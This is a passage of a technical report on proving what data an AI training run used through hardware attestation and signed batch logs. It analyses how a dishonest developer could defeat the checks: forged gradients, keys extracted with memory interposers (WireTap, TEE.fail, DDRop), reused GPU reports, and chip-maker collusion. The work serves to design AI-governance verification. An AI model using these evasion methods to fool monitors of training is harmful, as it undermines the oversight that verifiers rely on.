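If 1,250 servers checked one another directly, there would be 780,625 pairs to check. A coordinator can check them all with 1,250 checks. Each server must also check the coordinator's quote, or the Developer could substitute a coordinator that approves every server.

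Confidential-computing software already releases secrets only after attestation. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers include a protocol for a Key Broker Service, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that a virtual machine can receive secrets such as model decryption keys once its state has been verified. Ordinarily, the customer controls the key broker and wants it to refuse suspicious machines. A cheating Developer would want to admit one, so the coordinator must generate the keys itself and never reveal them to the Developer.

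NVIDIA also says attestation typically happens once, at startup. That suits a service that answers user queries, but a training run lasts for months. If certificates expired daily, each machine would have to produce a fresh quote every day.

The GPU count in step 3 prevents a server's owner from attesting, say, six of its eight GPUs and using the other two for something else. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page requires every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode and assigned to one virtual machine, but this is only a condition for NVIDIA's support, which a dishonest owner doesn't need.

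### Merging the logs

Each machine keeps the chained log described earlier. The coordinator divides the run into segments that end when the Developer saves a checkpoint of the weights. At the end of a segment, each machine sends its last log entry, and the coordinator builds a Merkle tree with one leaf per machine:

leaf = SHA256(segment ‖ slot ‖ first step ‖ last step ‖ last log entry)

It then adds the root of that tree to a second chain, which covers the whole run:

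run_s = SHA256(s ‖ member list ‖ log root ‖ weights before ‖ weights after ‖ run_(s−1))

Here s is the segment number, and the two weight values are hashes of the model at the start and end of the segment. The coordinator puts the latest run value into its own quote, so one signature covers every machine's log. For 1,250 machines, the final entries total 40 kilobytes per segment. A Verifier needs only 11 hashes, or 352 bytes, to confirm that one machine's log belongs to the run.

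Splitting the model across machines complicates this in two ways. First, machines that hold different parts of the same copy may load the same batch, and a simple total would count that batch more than once. Each log entry needs the number of the model copy that received the batch, and the Verifier needs the measured configuration that assigns machines to copies. Second, there may be no machine that holds all the weights. Each machine can hash its own part, and the "weights after" value can be the root of another Merkle tree over those hashes.

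### Four machines and one failure

Suppose servers A, B, C and D each hold eight B200s and a full copy of the model. Each server's loader reads 256 sequences per step, so the whole batch is 1,024 sequences. The Developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and each server reports its latest log entry to the coordinator every 100 steps.

The first segment runs normally. Each server reads 256,000 sequences. The coordinator combines the four last entries, a, b, c and d, by hashing the leaf for a with the leaf for b, the leaf for c with the leaf for d, and then the two results together. The coordinator also records the members A, B, C and D, the log root and the hash of the checkpoint.

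During the second segment, server C loses power just after step 1,450. Its last report covers step 1,400. The log of its final 50 steps, which lists 12,800 sequences, is lost because it existed only in protected memory. The coordinator marks the segment as abandoned, records that it produced no checkpoint, and cancels all four certificates.

When C restarts, it can't resume its old session. According to NVIDIA's guide, the keys shared by the driver and a GPU disappear when the driver shuts down, and the GPU will not open a new session until a reset has wiped it. C therefore has to produce new GPU reports, a new key pair and a new quote before the coordinator gives it slot 3 again. If C can't be repaired, a replacement server E goes through the same checks, and the member list shows that slot 3 now belongs to a machine with different chips.

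All four servers then load the checkpoint from step 1,000, and the coordinator confirms that the checkpoint's hash matches the one it recorded. The third segment repeats the abandoned steps and continues to step 2,000.

| Segment | Members | Steps | Sequences read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1–1,000 | 1,024,000 | Checkpoint saved |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 1,001–1,450 | 460,800 | Abandoned after C failed |
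| 3 | A, B, C (new keys), D | 1,001–2,000 | 1,024,000 | Checkpoint saved |

The Verifier concludes that 2,048,000 sequences, counting repeats, shaped the final weights.

The coordinator's program should let a run continue only from a step that every machine's log covers. A, B and D still have the weights from step 1,450 in memory, and continuing from there would save 450 steps, but those weights reflect the 12,800 sequences whose record was lost with C.

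A dishonest Developer could also cause a failure on purpose, abandon the segment, change the data and try again until it got a result it wanted. But if a measured program and an agreed seed fix the reading order, the third segment has to repeat the second segment's batches, and every server's log entry at step 1,400 must match the one it reported the first time. A replacement machine in slot 3 would also produce the same entry if the log uses the slot number instead of the chip's identity.

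The coordinator can crash, and the Developer could restore it from an old copy to create a second version of the run. The coordinator should therefore send each new run value to the Verifier immediately, as a single loader does with its log entries.

### An unattested machine that sends gradients

In the earlier example, an unprotected GPU returned a false gradient of −3 to pull an official weight toward a secret model. In a cluster, the Developer only has to forge one machine's share of the average. Suppose machines A, B and C compute gradients of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 for the weight. If D honestly computes 0.2, the average is 0.2. The Developer can make the average −3 by replacing D's gradient with −12.6, because (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 − 12.6) ÷ 4 = −3. The same method would work with one forged contribution out of 1,250. As before, a cap on gradient length would only slow this down, and all four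 batch logs would still be correct.

The certificates are meant to prevent this, since a machine without one can't connect to the others, but whether they do depends on the training program. Distributed training programs commonly read the number of machines and their addresses from environment settings, and Trail of Bits found that Meta's system had left settings of this kind unmeasured. An attested program should accept the member list only from the coordinator and should have no option to turn off network authentication for speed. On Hopper servers, the Developer could still try to interfere with the unencrypted NVLink connections inside the machine.

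*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, points out that a trusted computer can guarantee that a program fetched its data from a particular source, but not that the data is correct. Similarly, a signature on a gradient from an unattested server shows which server sent it, but not how the server computed it. The program should therefore accept a gradient only if the sender has also proved what code it ran and what data it read.

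A physical limit on the cluster's outside connections could back this up. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting the bandwidth in and out of a group of chips. Their example is 128 chips with fast links to one another and an external link that is fast enough for a chatbot's answers but too slow for training gradients. Inspectors could apply such a limit at the edge of a training cluster without seeing any code.

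The bandwidth limit would strongly hinder a hidden machine that contributed full gradients. For a model with 70 billion weights, one set of gradients at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which would take almost 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. But a Developer who wanted to change only an adapter with 100 million weights could send each update in 1.6 seconds, so the limit can't replace authentication inside the cluster.

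### A run split across data centers

Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training will let many data centers act as one, and that a covert project might spread its work over clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips. Ansari reports that startups have already pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

A Verifier can check a quote's signature from anywhere, so distance is not a problem for quotes. The coordinator at each site could produce its own run record, and a higher-level coordinator could merge these records the way each site merges its machines' logs. Traffic between sites would need software encryption, as traffic between servers does today.

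A greater difficulty is that many low-communication methods save bandwidth by having each site train on its own for many steps before sending the accumulated change in its weights. If the sites synchronize every 500 steps, one forged message can have as much influence as 500 forged gradients. Each site therefore has to send a signed record of its starting weights, batches and resulting weights with each change, and the receiving site checks that record before averaging the changes.

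If one of four sites refuses to take part, perhaps because it is in a country outside the agreement, the other three can still prove which data they read. But they can't prove that the model was trained only on that data, because the averaging mixes the effects of the fourth site's unknown data into every weight. The Verifier has to treat the whole model as unverified from the first exchange with that site onward.

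The Verifier may also need to know where the sites are, for example to send inspectors or read power meters. Ansari describes a method in which trusted servers at known places send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time its answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer limits how far away the chip can be. A proposal that Ansari cites would need several dozen such servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years. The method locates whatever holds the chip's key, so it fails if the Developer has copied the key elsewhere.

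### A cluster with chips from several makers

Mixing AMD and Intel processors in a cluster is manageable. NVIDIA's list of supported platforms includes hosts with either, so even a cluster that uses only NVIDIA GPUs can produce two kinds of quote. The same loader then has two sets of reference values, and the Verifier must confirm that both sets correspond to the same software.

Attestation is harder when a cluster mixes accelerators from different makers, because each maker has its own certificates, firmware values, revocation lists and definition of a protected mode. Nertney and Gilson report inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policies. Kostal and colleagues are drafting a common format that could help, but their draft is specific to Intel TDX. GPUs from different makers would also normally exchange gradients through their hosts and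 the network, so protecting this traffic would depend on software even within a single building.

Some accelerators have no confidential mode. If server D in the example used such chips, a quarter of each averaged gradient would come from unprotected hardware. Other servers could recompute a random 10% of D's steps, as in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, using about 2.5% of the cluster's computing. As before, these checks would tolerate rounding differences and could miss a few forged steps.

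The coordinator should therefore record what kind of evidence each machine supplied, not just that the machine passed.

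## Whether the signing key can be extracted

Every quote in a training cluster depends on a secret key inside a machine that the Developer may own. If the Developer obtains that key, it can sign any batch log it likes. This harms the Verifier, whereas a leak of training data to outsiders harms the Developer. A side channel that would be a privacy problem in a cloud can therefore void the proof when the quotes are used to verify a treaty.

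### Which secrets the proof needs

*Laminator* does not treat leaks of the model or the training data as a security concern, because the system is meant to prove facts rather than keep secrets. A leaked attestation key would break the proof, but the paper leaves that risk to the platform's manufacturer.

This is right about the training corpus, but an attested loader has to keep several other secrets from its owner. The coordinator that admits machines to a run holds a signing key, and each server holds a private key for its connections. A Developer who read either key could bring an unattested machine into the run without needing the chip maker's keys. The random draws that decide which training steps a TEE recomputes also have to stay secret. If the Verifier supplies a confidential list of forbidden texts for a test inside the TEE, a Developer who reads the list can rewrite its documents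 to avoid a match.

In *Laminator*, the enclave can create an additional, ordinary signing key when it starts and have the hardware attest to it once, which avoids a slow hardware signature on every answer. Each later signature takes less than 5 milliseconds, but anyone who extracts this key can sign false answers.

An owner may also be able to alter protected memory without reading it. If the loader works from an old or changed copy of its own data, the log can be wrong even if every key is safe.

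### The attacks of autumn 2025

In September and October 2025, two academic teams disclosed three attacks on the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. All three use an interposer, a small device between the memory module and the motherboard, so the attacker has to open the server.

According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the WireTap attack to recover the key that signs SGX quotes, with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000. SC World's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took 45 minutes. The researchers then used forged attestations against four blockchain networks that relied on SGX. On the test version of one of them, Secret Network, they received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys.

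Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a module that cost less than 50 euros to access memory that Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV should have protected. It got past the software fixes that Intel and AMD had issued for an earlier attack by the same team. KU Leuven says that someone with brief access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

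Both September attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel's TDX servers, which would host an attested loader, use DDR5 and seemed safe from such attacks until a month later, when the Georgia Tech and Purdue team released *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The team observed DDR5 traffic with equipment that also cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They recovered Intel's provisioning certification key, which certifies the attestation key, from a machine that Intel's checking software rated "UpToDate", its best rating.

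| Attack | Disclosed | Products | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Provisioning certification key (Intel); a program's signing keys (AMD) |

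For AMD, the TEE.fail researchers' summary describes extracting only the signing keys of a program running inside a confidential virtual machine. That is narrower than the account on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, which lists AMD attestation keys among the things extracted. AMD's separate security processor signs attestation reports, whereas Intel's signing programs keep their keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them. On AMD the attack would still expose a loader's or a coordinator's own keys.

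TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which is an obstacle for a thief but not for the server's owner. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* puts the time needed at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts it at about fifteen. One version of the equipment fits in a briefcase, and the attacker doesn't need to leave it connected.

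All three attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, and an observer can learn something from the repeats. It also lacks replay protection, so if an attacker puts back an old piece of encrypted memory, the processor decrypts it as though it were current.

Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, did not have these weaknesses. But it protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory, and its stronger encryption slows a machine down badly when it has to protect the terabyte or so in a server. Sakurai (2026) judges in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

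### What a stolen key is worth

Suppose a Developer has extracted the provisioning certification key from one of its TDX servers and must pass the eight checks described earlier. It generates its own attestation key and signs it with the extracted key, which Intel's real certificate covers. The signatures pass and the firmware level comes back as "UpToDate". The Developer fills in the hash of the agreed virtual firmware, the register values that match the approved event log, and a debug flag of zero. It can sign a new quote for each nonce the Verifier sends. The forged quote doesn't have to come from an Intel processor. TEE.fail produced a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at the highest trust level.

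Chuang and colleagues got past the GPU check without extracting NVIDIA's key. NVIDIA's reports don't identify the virtual machine, so the researchers presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer and ran their own work with no protection. A Developer with thousands of GPUs could set one aside to answer the Verifier's challenges.

None of these researchers reports extracting the key from an NVIDIA GPU. This is weak evidence that the key is safe, because Gu and colleagues warn that the proprietary parts of NVIDIA's system still hinder security analysis.

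Each provisioning key belongs to one processor, and its certificate carries that processor's identifier. If the coordinator rejected duplicate identifiers, the Developer would have to extract a separate key for each server it wanted to fake. For 1,250 servers at fifteen minutes each, that would take about thirteen days of continuous work. But one stolen key would be enough to forge the coordinator's own quote and give the Verifier a flawless record of a run that never took place. The Developer could also use one key to forge a single server's quote, then have that server send false gradients to the others.

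A stolen key does not let the Developer rewrite log entries that the Verifier already holds. If the Developer sent its entries every hour and stole the key in the third month, the records from the first two months would still be reliable. But the Verifier has no way to tell whether or when the theft happened.

### Outside the threat model

Chip makers publish a threat model listing the attacks that a product is supposed to withstand. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that physical interposer attacks are out of scope and confirms that the result extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, cannot repair the memory encryption in existing chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*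 (2025) likewise announces no mitigations, for the same reason. NVIDIA replied that physical controls, combined with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

These answers are reasonable for a cloud, but the makers have not always been clear about the limit. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* found material in which NVIDIA promised protection even against people with physical access to the servers.

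*Laminator* relies on the platform's maker to protect the attestation key, but Intel and AMD rely on whoever runs the building to keep attackers away from the hardware. If the Developer whose training data is being checked runs the building, the only party left to protect the key is the one with a motive to steal it.

TEE.fail suggests that programs mix a changing counter into each block of their data so that the encrypted text doesn't repeat. A loader could do this for its own memory, but Intel would have to do it for the programs that sign quotes. The counter would help only against attackers who read the memory traffic.

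In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that an attacker does not need to read memory. Their device drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data, which still decrypts correctly. They call the missing guarantee freshness. On Intel TDX, they used the device to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports, without needing a bug in the victim's software. The attack also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD. The earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, so a Verifier could look for signs of it. DDRop works at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker also needs control of the server, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes, but the owner already has that control.

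### Flaws in firmware

Attacks that use only software matter less to a Verifier than interposers do, because chip makers accept responsibility for software attacks and can often repair the damage. AMD designed its signing keys to allow such repairs.

Each AMD processor contains a permanent root secret. For firmware with version number v, from 0 to 255, the processor hashes the root secret 255 − v times and derives the signing key from the result. Version 9 firmware gets the value after 246 hashes, and version 8 gets the value after 247. Version 9 can compute version 8's value by hashing once more, but version 8 cannot go the other way, because nobody can reverse the hash. If attackers break version 8, AMD releases version 9 and Verifiers stop accepting signatures from version 8. (In practice each layer of firmware has its own version number, and the processor repeats the procedure for each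 layer.)

The scheme fails if someone gets the root secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from an EPYC Milan processor, part of the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version, so updating the firmware no longer helps.

Their attack begins with old firmware and a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. When they reported the extraction in April 2026, AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depended on a vulnerability that was already public. That would not reassure a Verifier, because AMD cannot change the flawed code once it has made the chip, and a server's owner can reinstall old firmware at any time. The safe course is for the Verifier to refuse all Milan processors.

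Newer AMD flaws appeared in 2026. XCA's *Mior* describes a software-only attack that leaves important memory protections uninitialized when the machine starts. A malicious host can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover a confidential virtual machine's state from inside the processor, partly through gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier attack. By *Laminator*'s argument, SKYFALL is only a privacy problem, but it would become an integrity problem if the stolen state included the coordinator's signing key.

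According to Shen and Qin, AMD has responded to earlier flaws in this family by releasing new firmware or microcode with higher version numbers. One of those flaws, which Google found in early 2025, let a host load malicious microcode. A Verifier who requires the newest version gets most of the benefit of these updates, but has no protection against a flaw that the Developer has found and kept secret.

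### After a key leaks

If Intel learns that someone has stolen a key, it can add the key's certificate to its revocation lists, and Verifiers will then reject the key. But revocation depends on somebody reporting the theft, and a Developer who extracted the key from its own server won't report it.

Elod raised a related problem in the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*. A thief could extract the key from a processor months or years before the buyer installs it, for example if the chip is second-hand, and use the key later. Elod asked whether an owner could restore trust by renewing the keys, auditing the machine and then locking it up.

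Intel's hardware allows a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identity. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that endorsements of the old identity then stop matching. This is a good remedy for an honest buyer of a used server. A Verifier, however, would have to witness the reset and guard the server from then on, because a Developer left alone with it could extract the new key the same day.

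### Guarding the machine

The hardware cannot protect its key from a patient owner, so the Verifier has to control access to the hardware. Most published defences assume that an honest organization looks after the machine, and it is less clear whether they would work against a Developer who has months alone with its own servers.

**Tamper-evident enclosures.** The attack itself leaves no trace, but breaking a seal over the server's case and memory slots would. The seal has to go on before the Developer first gets the machine, or straight after a witnessed reset. After that, any broken seal should disqualify the server until an inspector has reset it. Memory modules fail, so a large cluster would regularly need to open cases for legitimate repairs, each of which would need a witness. An owner with months alone can also practise on identical enclosures until it can open and reseal one convincingly.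 Seals therefore raise the cost of cheating above the $1,000 for the electronics, by an amount that depends on the quality of the seal and how often somebody inspects it.

Large cloud companies protect their data centers with armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that an interposer attack in such a building would be hard to keep secret, since many people would have to know about it and one of them might talk. A government order is much easier to keep secret. The review gives the example of US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023.

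The cloud provider's guards are a good defence against a company that rents its servers. They are not a defence against a state that trains models in its own data centers or can give orders to the provider, because that state controls the guards. The Verifier would then need its own people or cameras on site, watching all the time. At fifteen minutes per server, a six-hour camera failure gives one person time to extract 24 keys. Continuous watching is the only measure here that removes the owner's unsupervised time, but it is also the kind of intrusion that signed logs were supposed to make unnecessary.

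**Registered machines.** An ordinary quote shows that the processor is genuine but not who has custody of it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google's cloud publishes the firmware for its TDX machines and adds no signature of its own to the quote. Someone could run the same firmware in a basement and produce a quote that looks the same. A Developer could therefore train at home and claim to have trained in a guarded data center.

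Several schemes close this gap by having the custodian sign a statement about each processor. In Sakurai's design, the organization that manages a server signs a certificate over the processor's unique identifier, and the Verifier checks that the identifier in the quote matches the one in the certificate. This adds about 5 milliseconds to a check and works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. A key stolen from an unregistered machine fails the check because its certificate carries the wrong identifier. The organization can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

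Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) is a draft of a standard format for it. AMD gives registered cloud providers a signing key that shows which provider a report came from. Sakurai criticizes Rezabek and colleagues' approach of also checking the server's Trusted Platform Module, because that chip adds its own weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond.

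According to the Ritual engineer's review, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Secret Network, for example, now keeps a list of trusted machines. Operators with money at stake no longer accept an attestation quote alone from an unknown party.

However, the endorsement depends on trusting the organization that gives it, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach that organization's own machines. If the Developer is the organization, the certificate shows only that the server belongs to the Developer, which the Verifier already knew. Registration is useful when an independent party holds the machines. Otherwise it serves only as an inventory, which would stop the Developer from using keys from chips the Verifier has never seen. That helps if the registered machines are also monitored.

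Frequent key renewal limits the damage from a thief who has since lost access, but it does very little against an owner, who can extract the new key as easily as the old one. Intel and AMD keys change when the firmware version does, and a coordinator can make its own certificates expire daily. Daily expiry may not even inconvenience the Developer, who can sign each day's fresh quote with the extracted provisioning key until the firmware changes.

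**Evidence from other sources.** Buying servers from both Intel and AMD would force the Developer to defeat two designs, but TEE.fail and DDRop affect both. Running the same job with several operators gives stronger evidence. According to the Ritual engineer's review, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, so each additional operator helps. For a frontier model, this would multiply the cost of training, and the operators would have to get identical or nearly identical results. The Verifier's own power meters could also expose training while forged records declared the cluster idle. If the Verifier can recompute a sample of the training steps, a stolen key also does not help a Developer whose declared data fails to reproduce its checkpoints.

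## Who must be trusted besides the developer

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA issue the certificates that make a signing key valid, so any of them could forge a quote without access to a server, whereas a Developer would first have to steal a key. A Verifier who relies on a signed batch log must therefore also trust several companies that have no part in the training run.

### Who could falsify the proof

The CPU maker could falsify the most. If Intel generated a key pair on an ordinary computer and certified it as belonging to a real processor, whoever held the private key could forge quotes as freely as a Developer with a stolen key. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that for any chip maker, anyone who can certify a key can produce valid reports without having the chip.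 The Verifier might notice if two certificates turned up for one processor. Major web browsers already expect the companies that certify websites to log each certificate publicly, and a Verifier could likewise reject any processor certificate that Intel had not published.

NVIDIA could forge a GPU's report in the same way, or it could cheat more subtly. It signs the GPU's firmware, supplies the reference values that the Verifier uses to judge that firmware, and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. It could therefore sign firmware that returned gradients computed from other data and publish matching reference values, so that the report looked normal. Firmware also takes part in measuring itself, as Baker and colleagues point out, so malicious firmware might hide what it does. Recomputing some training steps on another maker's chips could expose the fraud if the false gradients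 differed from the true ones by more than ordinary rounding.

The factory that makes a chip could add or change circuits, or keep copies of the secret keys it burns into the chip. It could do this to only a few chips, such as those going to one customer. A detailed scan would show that an altered chip differs from the design, but only if that chip is among those scanned.

The checking service is easier to police. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk by Bursell, the head of an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, describes a service that examines the signature and measurement in a quote and tells the user whether to accept it. A dishonest operator could approve a forged quote or reject a genuine one. The Verifier can avoid this by running the check itself with open-source software such as Veraison, though it still needs the makers' certificates and revocation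 lists. If a maker knew a key had been stolen and left it off the list, outsiders would probably never find out. If it revoked an honest Developer's keys, the Developer would know at once because its proofs would start to fail.

The people who write the measured software, which includes the virtual firmware and operating system as well as the loader, must also be trusted. They could plant a flaw that lets the Developer take over the loader after the hardware has measured it. Outsiders can search source code for such a flaw, which they cannot do with a finished chip, but there is a lot to read. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code, and that people found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years despite decades of scrutiny. An operating system built only for verification could be much smaller. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines,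 and a security expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed thought one of them would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

The Verifier must also know that the program was compiled from the code the Verifier read. According to Gloria Z, when a build is not reproducible, companies often have a service such as GitHub Actions compile the program and sign a statement of where it came from, but the Verifier must then trust the service's operator not to lie.

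### Two rival states

Suppose the United States and China agree on a rule about training data, and labs in both countries train on American hardware. Every quote would then rely on certificates from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, which are all American companies.

Before China could rely on a log from an American lab, it would have to believe three things for which the log provides no evidence: that no US agency had ordered or persuaded a chipmaker to certify a false key, that the chips had no hidden functions, and that the lab had not extracted a key from its own servers.

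A log from a Chinese lab would give the United States much better evidence than a log from an American lab would give China. The United States would know, or could find out, what the American hardware makers had done, so its main worry would be key theft by the lab.

China would take another risk by submitting logs. An American agency with a certified key could sign a quote showing that a Chinese lab had trained on forbidden data. China could deny it and produce its own log, but a third country looking only at the signatures could not tell which was false. The hardware makers could also revoke the keys of Chinese servers during a dispute, and honest labs could then no longer prove what they had trained on.

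If the Chinese lab used chips from a Chinese company such as Huawei instead, the United States would have the same doubts about that company that China has about Intel. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced some form of confidential computing.

The best argument that the chip makers would stay honest is commercial. Intel and NVIDIA sell worldwide, and one proven forgery would give every foreign buyer a reason to leave. This is a good reason to doubt that a maker would forge quotes routinely, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would forge a single quote for the coordinator of one important run, because few people would need to know. Gloria Z thinks collusion by chip makers is not far-fetched when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake, and that relying only on makers from one country is "likely unacceptable".

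Past suspicions would also make a rival wary. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think a similar weakness in a chip's physical defenses might be even harder to spot, because designing such defenses is a much less established science than cryptography.

A state can also openly order changes to chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such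 as periodic audits. In November 2026 lawmakers were negotiating to include the bill in the annual defense bill, with a final text expected in December.

The bill concerns where chips are and does not require anyone to sign false attestation quotes. But if the mechanism were in firmware, the chip's maker would sign it, and an attested loader depends on that same signature. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American law can control what an American chip does.

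Outsiders also know little about what the makers can do, as the debate over the bill shows. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

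### Whether the market will harden the hardware

Some people expect ordinary business to solve much of this. Companies that sell private AI services need customers to believe that the company cannot read their messages, and Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the startup Tinfoil have all published designs based on protected hardware. A user's app checks such a service in nearly the same way an auditor would, by verifying a quote, comparing the measurement with a published program and opening an encrypted connection. Gloria Z argues that governments could therefore add a checklist to systems that companies already run, instead of forcing them to adopt a separate compliance system. The companies would also pay for many of the fixes, because they have commercial reasons to protect models too large for one machine and to let outsiders audit secret software.

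Bursell describes how a protected machine could sign a certificate for the datasets and the training program, which would then be loaded with the finished model into a second protected machine that answers users' questions. Each answer could then be traced back to the original data. An attested loader needs that chain, and a large industry is already building parts of it.

Customers of confidential-computing services want protection from whoever runs the server. In Bursell's example, a user doesn't trust a colleague to run a program honestly and relies on a signature that leads back to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Customers have little reason to pay for protection against those companies. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little from making its service withstand extreme adversaries. Where checks are a nuisance, people put off updates, ignore revoked keys and even replace signature checks with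 ones that do nothing.

Chip makers' security habits are a further reason for caution. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research labs to attack their products. In 2025 NVIDIA said it had no program that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. That number is alarming, but it also shows that people are looking for flaws, and wide commercial use would help by encouraging that search.

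Gloria Z is optimistic about the technology but considers hardware auditability its biggest problem. She expects years of testing to deal with most software bugs, and perhaps physical and side-channel attacks as well. There are known ways to achieve reproducible builds and open chip designs, but they need money and will. She sees no settled answer to the chip makers' control of the keys. Letting an auditor into the factory would help, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. Commercial demand is likely to produce better measured software and wider GPU support, but seems much less likely to reduce the makers' control of the keys.

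Scher and Thiergart are more skeptical about current chips. In November 2024 they warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026 support that warning. They also call computing infrastructure that all parties trust "a tall order". They put more weight on physical access, since inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. These measures are a good defense against a Developer who tampers with its servers, but they cannot reveal that Intel has certified a false key in its own offices.

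A different view is that rival states don't need a chip they both trust. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, says that attestation quotes from hardware inside an adversary's data center are probably insufficient alone against a state, and that measuring from outside is likely to be more robust against some kinds of manipulation. Baker and colleagues note that chip designers often have to trade security against speed, though existing chips may prove secure enough. They propose separate devices such as power sensors, along with trusted chips that recompute samples of the declared work. The Verifier can buy these from suppliers it trusts, so it would not have to trust the Developer's chip maker.

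### Taking the keys away from the chip makers

With secure boot, a chip's maker normally approves its firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties might transfer this authority to an agreed Verifier by revoking the maker's key, so that the maker could no longer change the firmware on its own.

Inspectors could record each chip's public attestation key so that the Verifier, rather than the chip's maker, certifies it. A key that only Intel had certified would then be invalid. This would not help if the maker had kept a copy of the chip's private key. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions as a possible solution. These derive a chip's identity from tiny random differences in its manufacture, so the maker does not have to generate a key and put it in the chip.

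The Verifier would also need its own reference values, because it could no longer accept the maker's. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two parties create them together by emulating a correct startup inside an environment that hides the Developer's private code.

If one Verifier alone could approve firmware updates for the Developer's chips, a rival state in that role could use an update to spy or cause damage. Both sides should therefore have to approve each update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a device that accepts an update only if enough parties on an agreed list have authorized it.

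Revoking keys is routine in cryptography, but Baker and colleagues say only that this use of it "may be feasible". It would probably need the makers' cooperation, since accelerators with secure boot reject firmware that the maker hasn't signed. The transfer also doesn't protect against a flaw in the circuits.

### Inspecting the chips

To trust the circuits, the Verifier has to establish that the manufactured chip matches its design and that the design has no backdoor.

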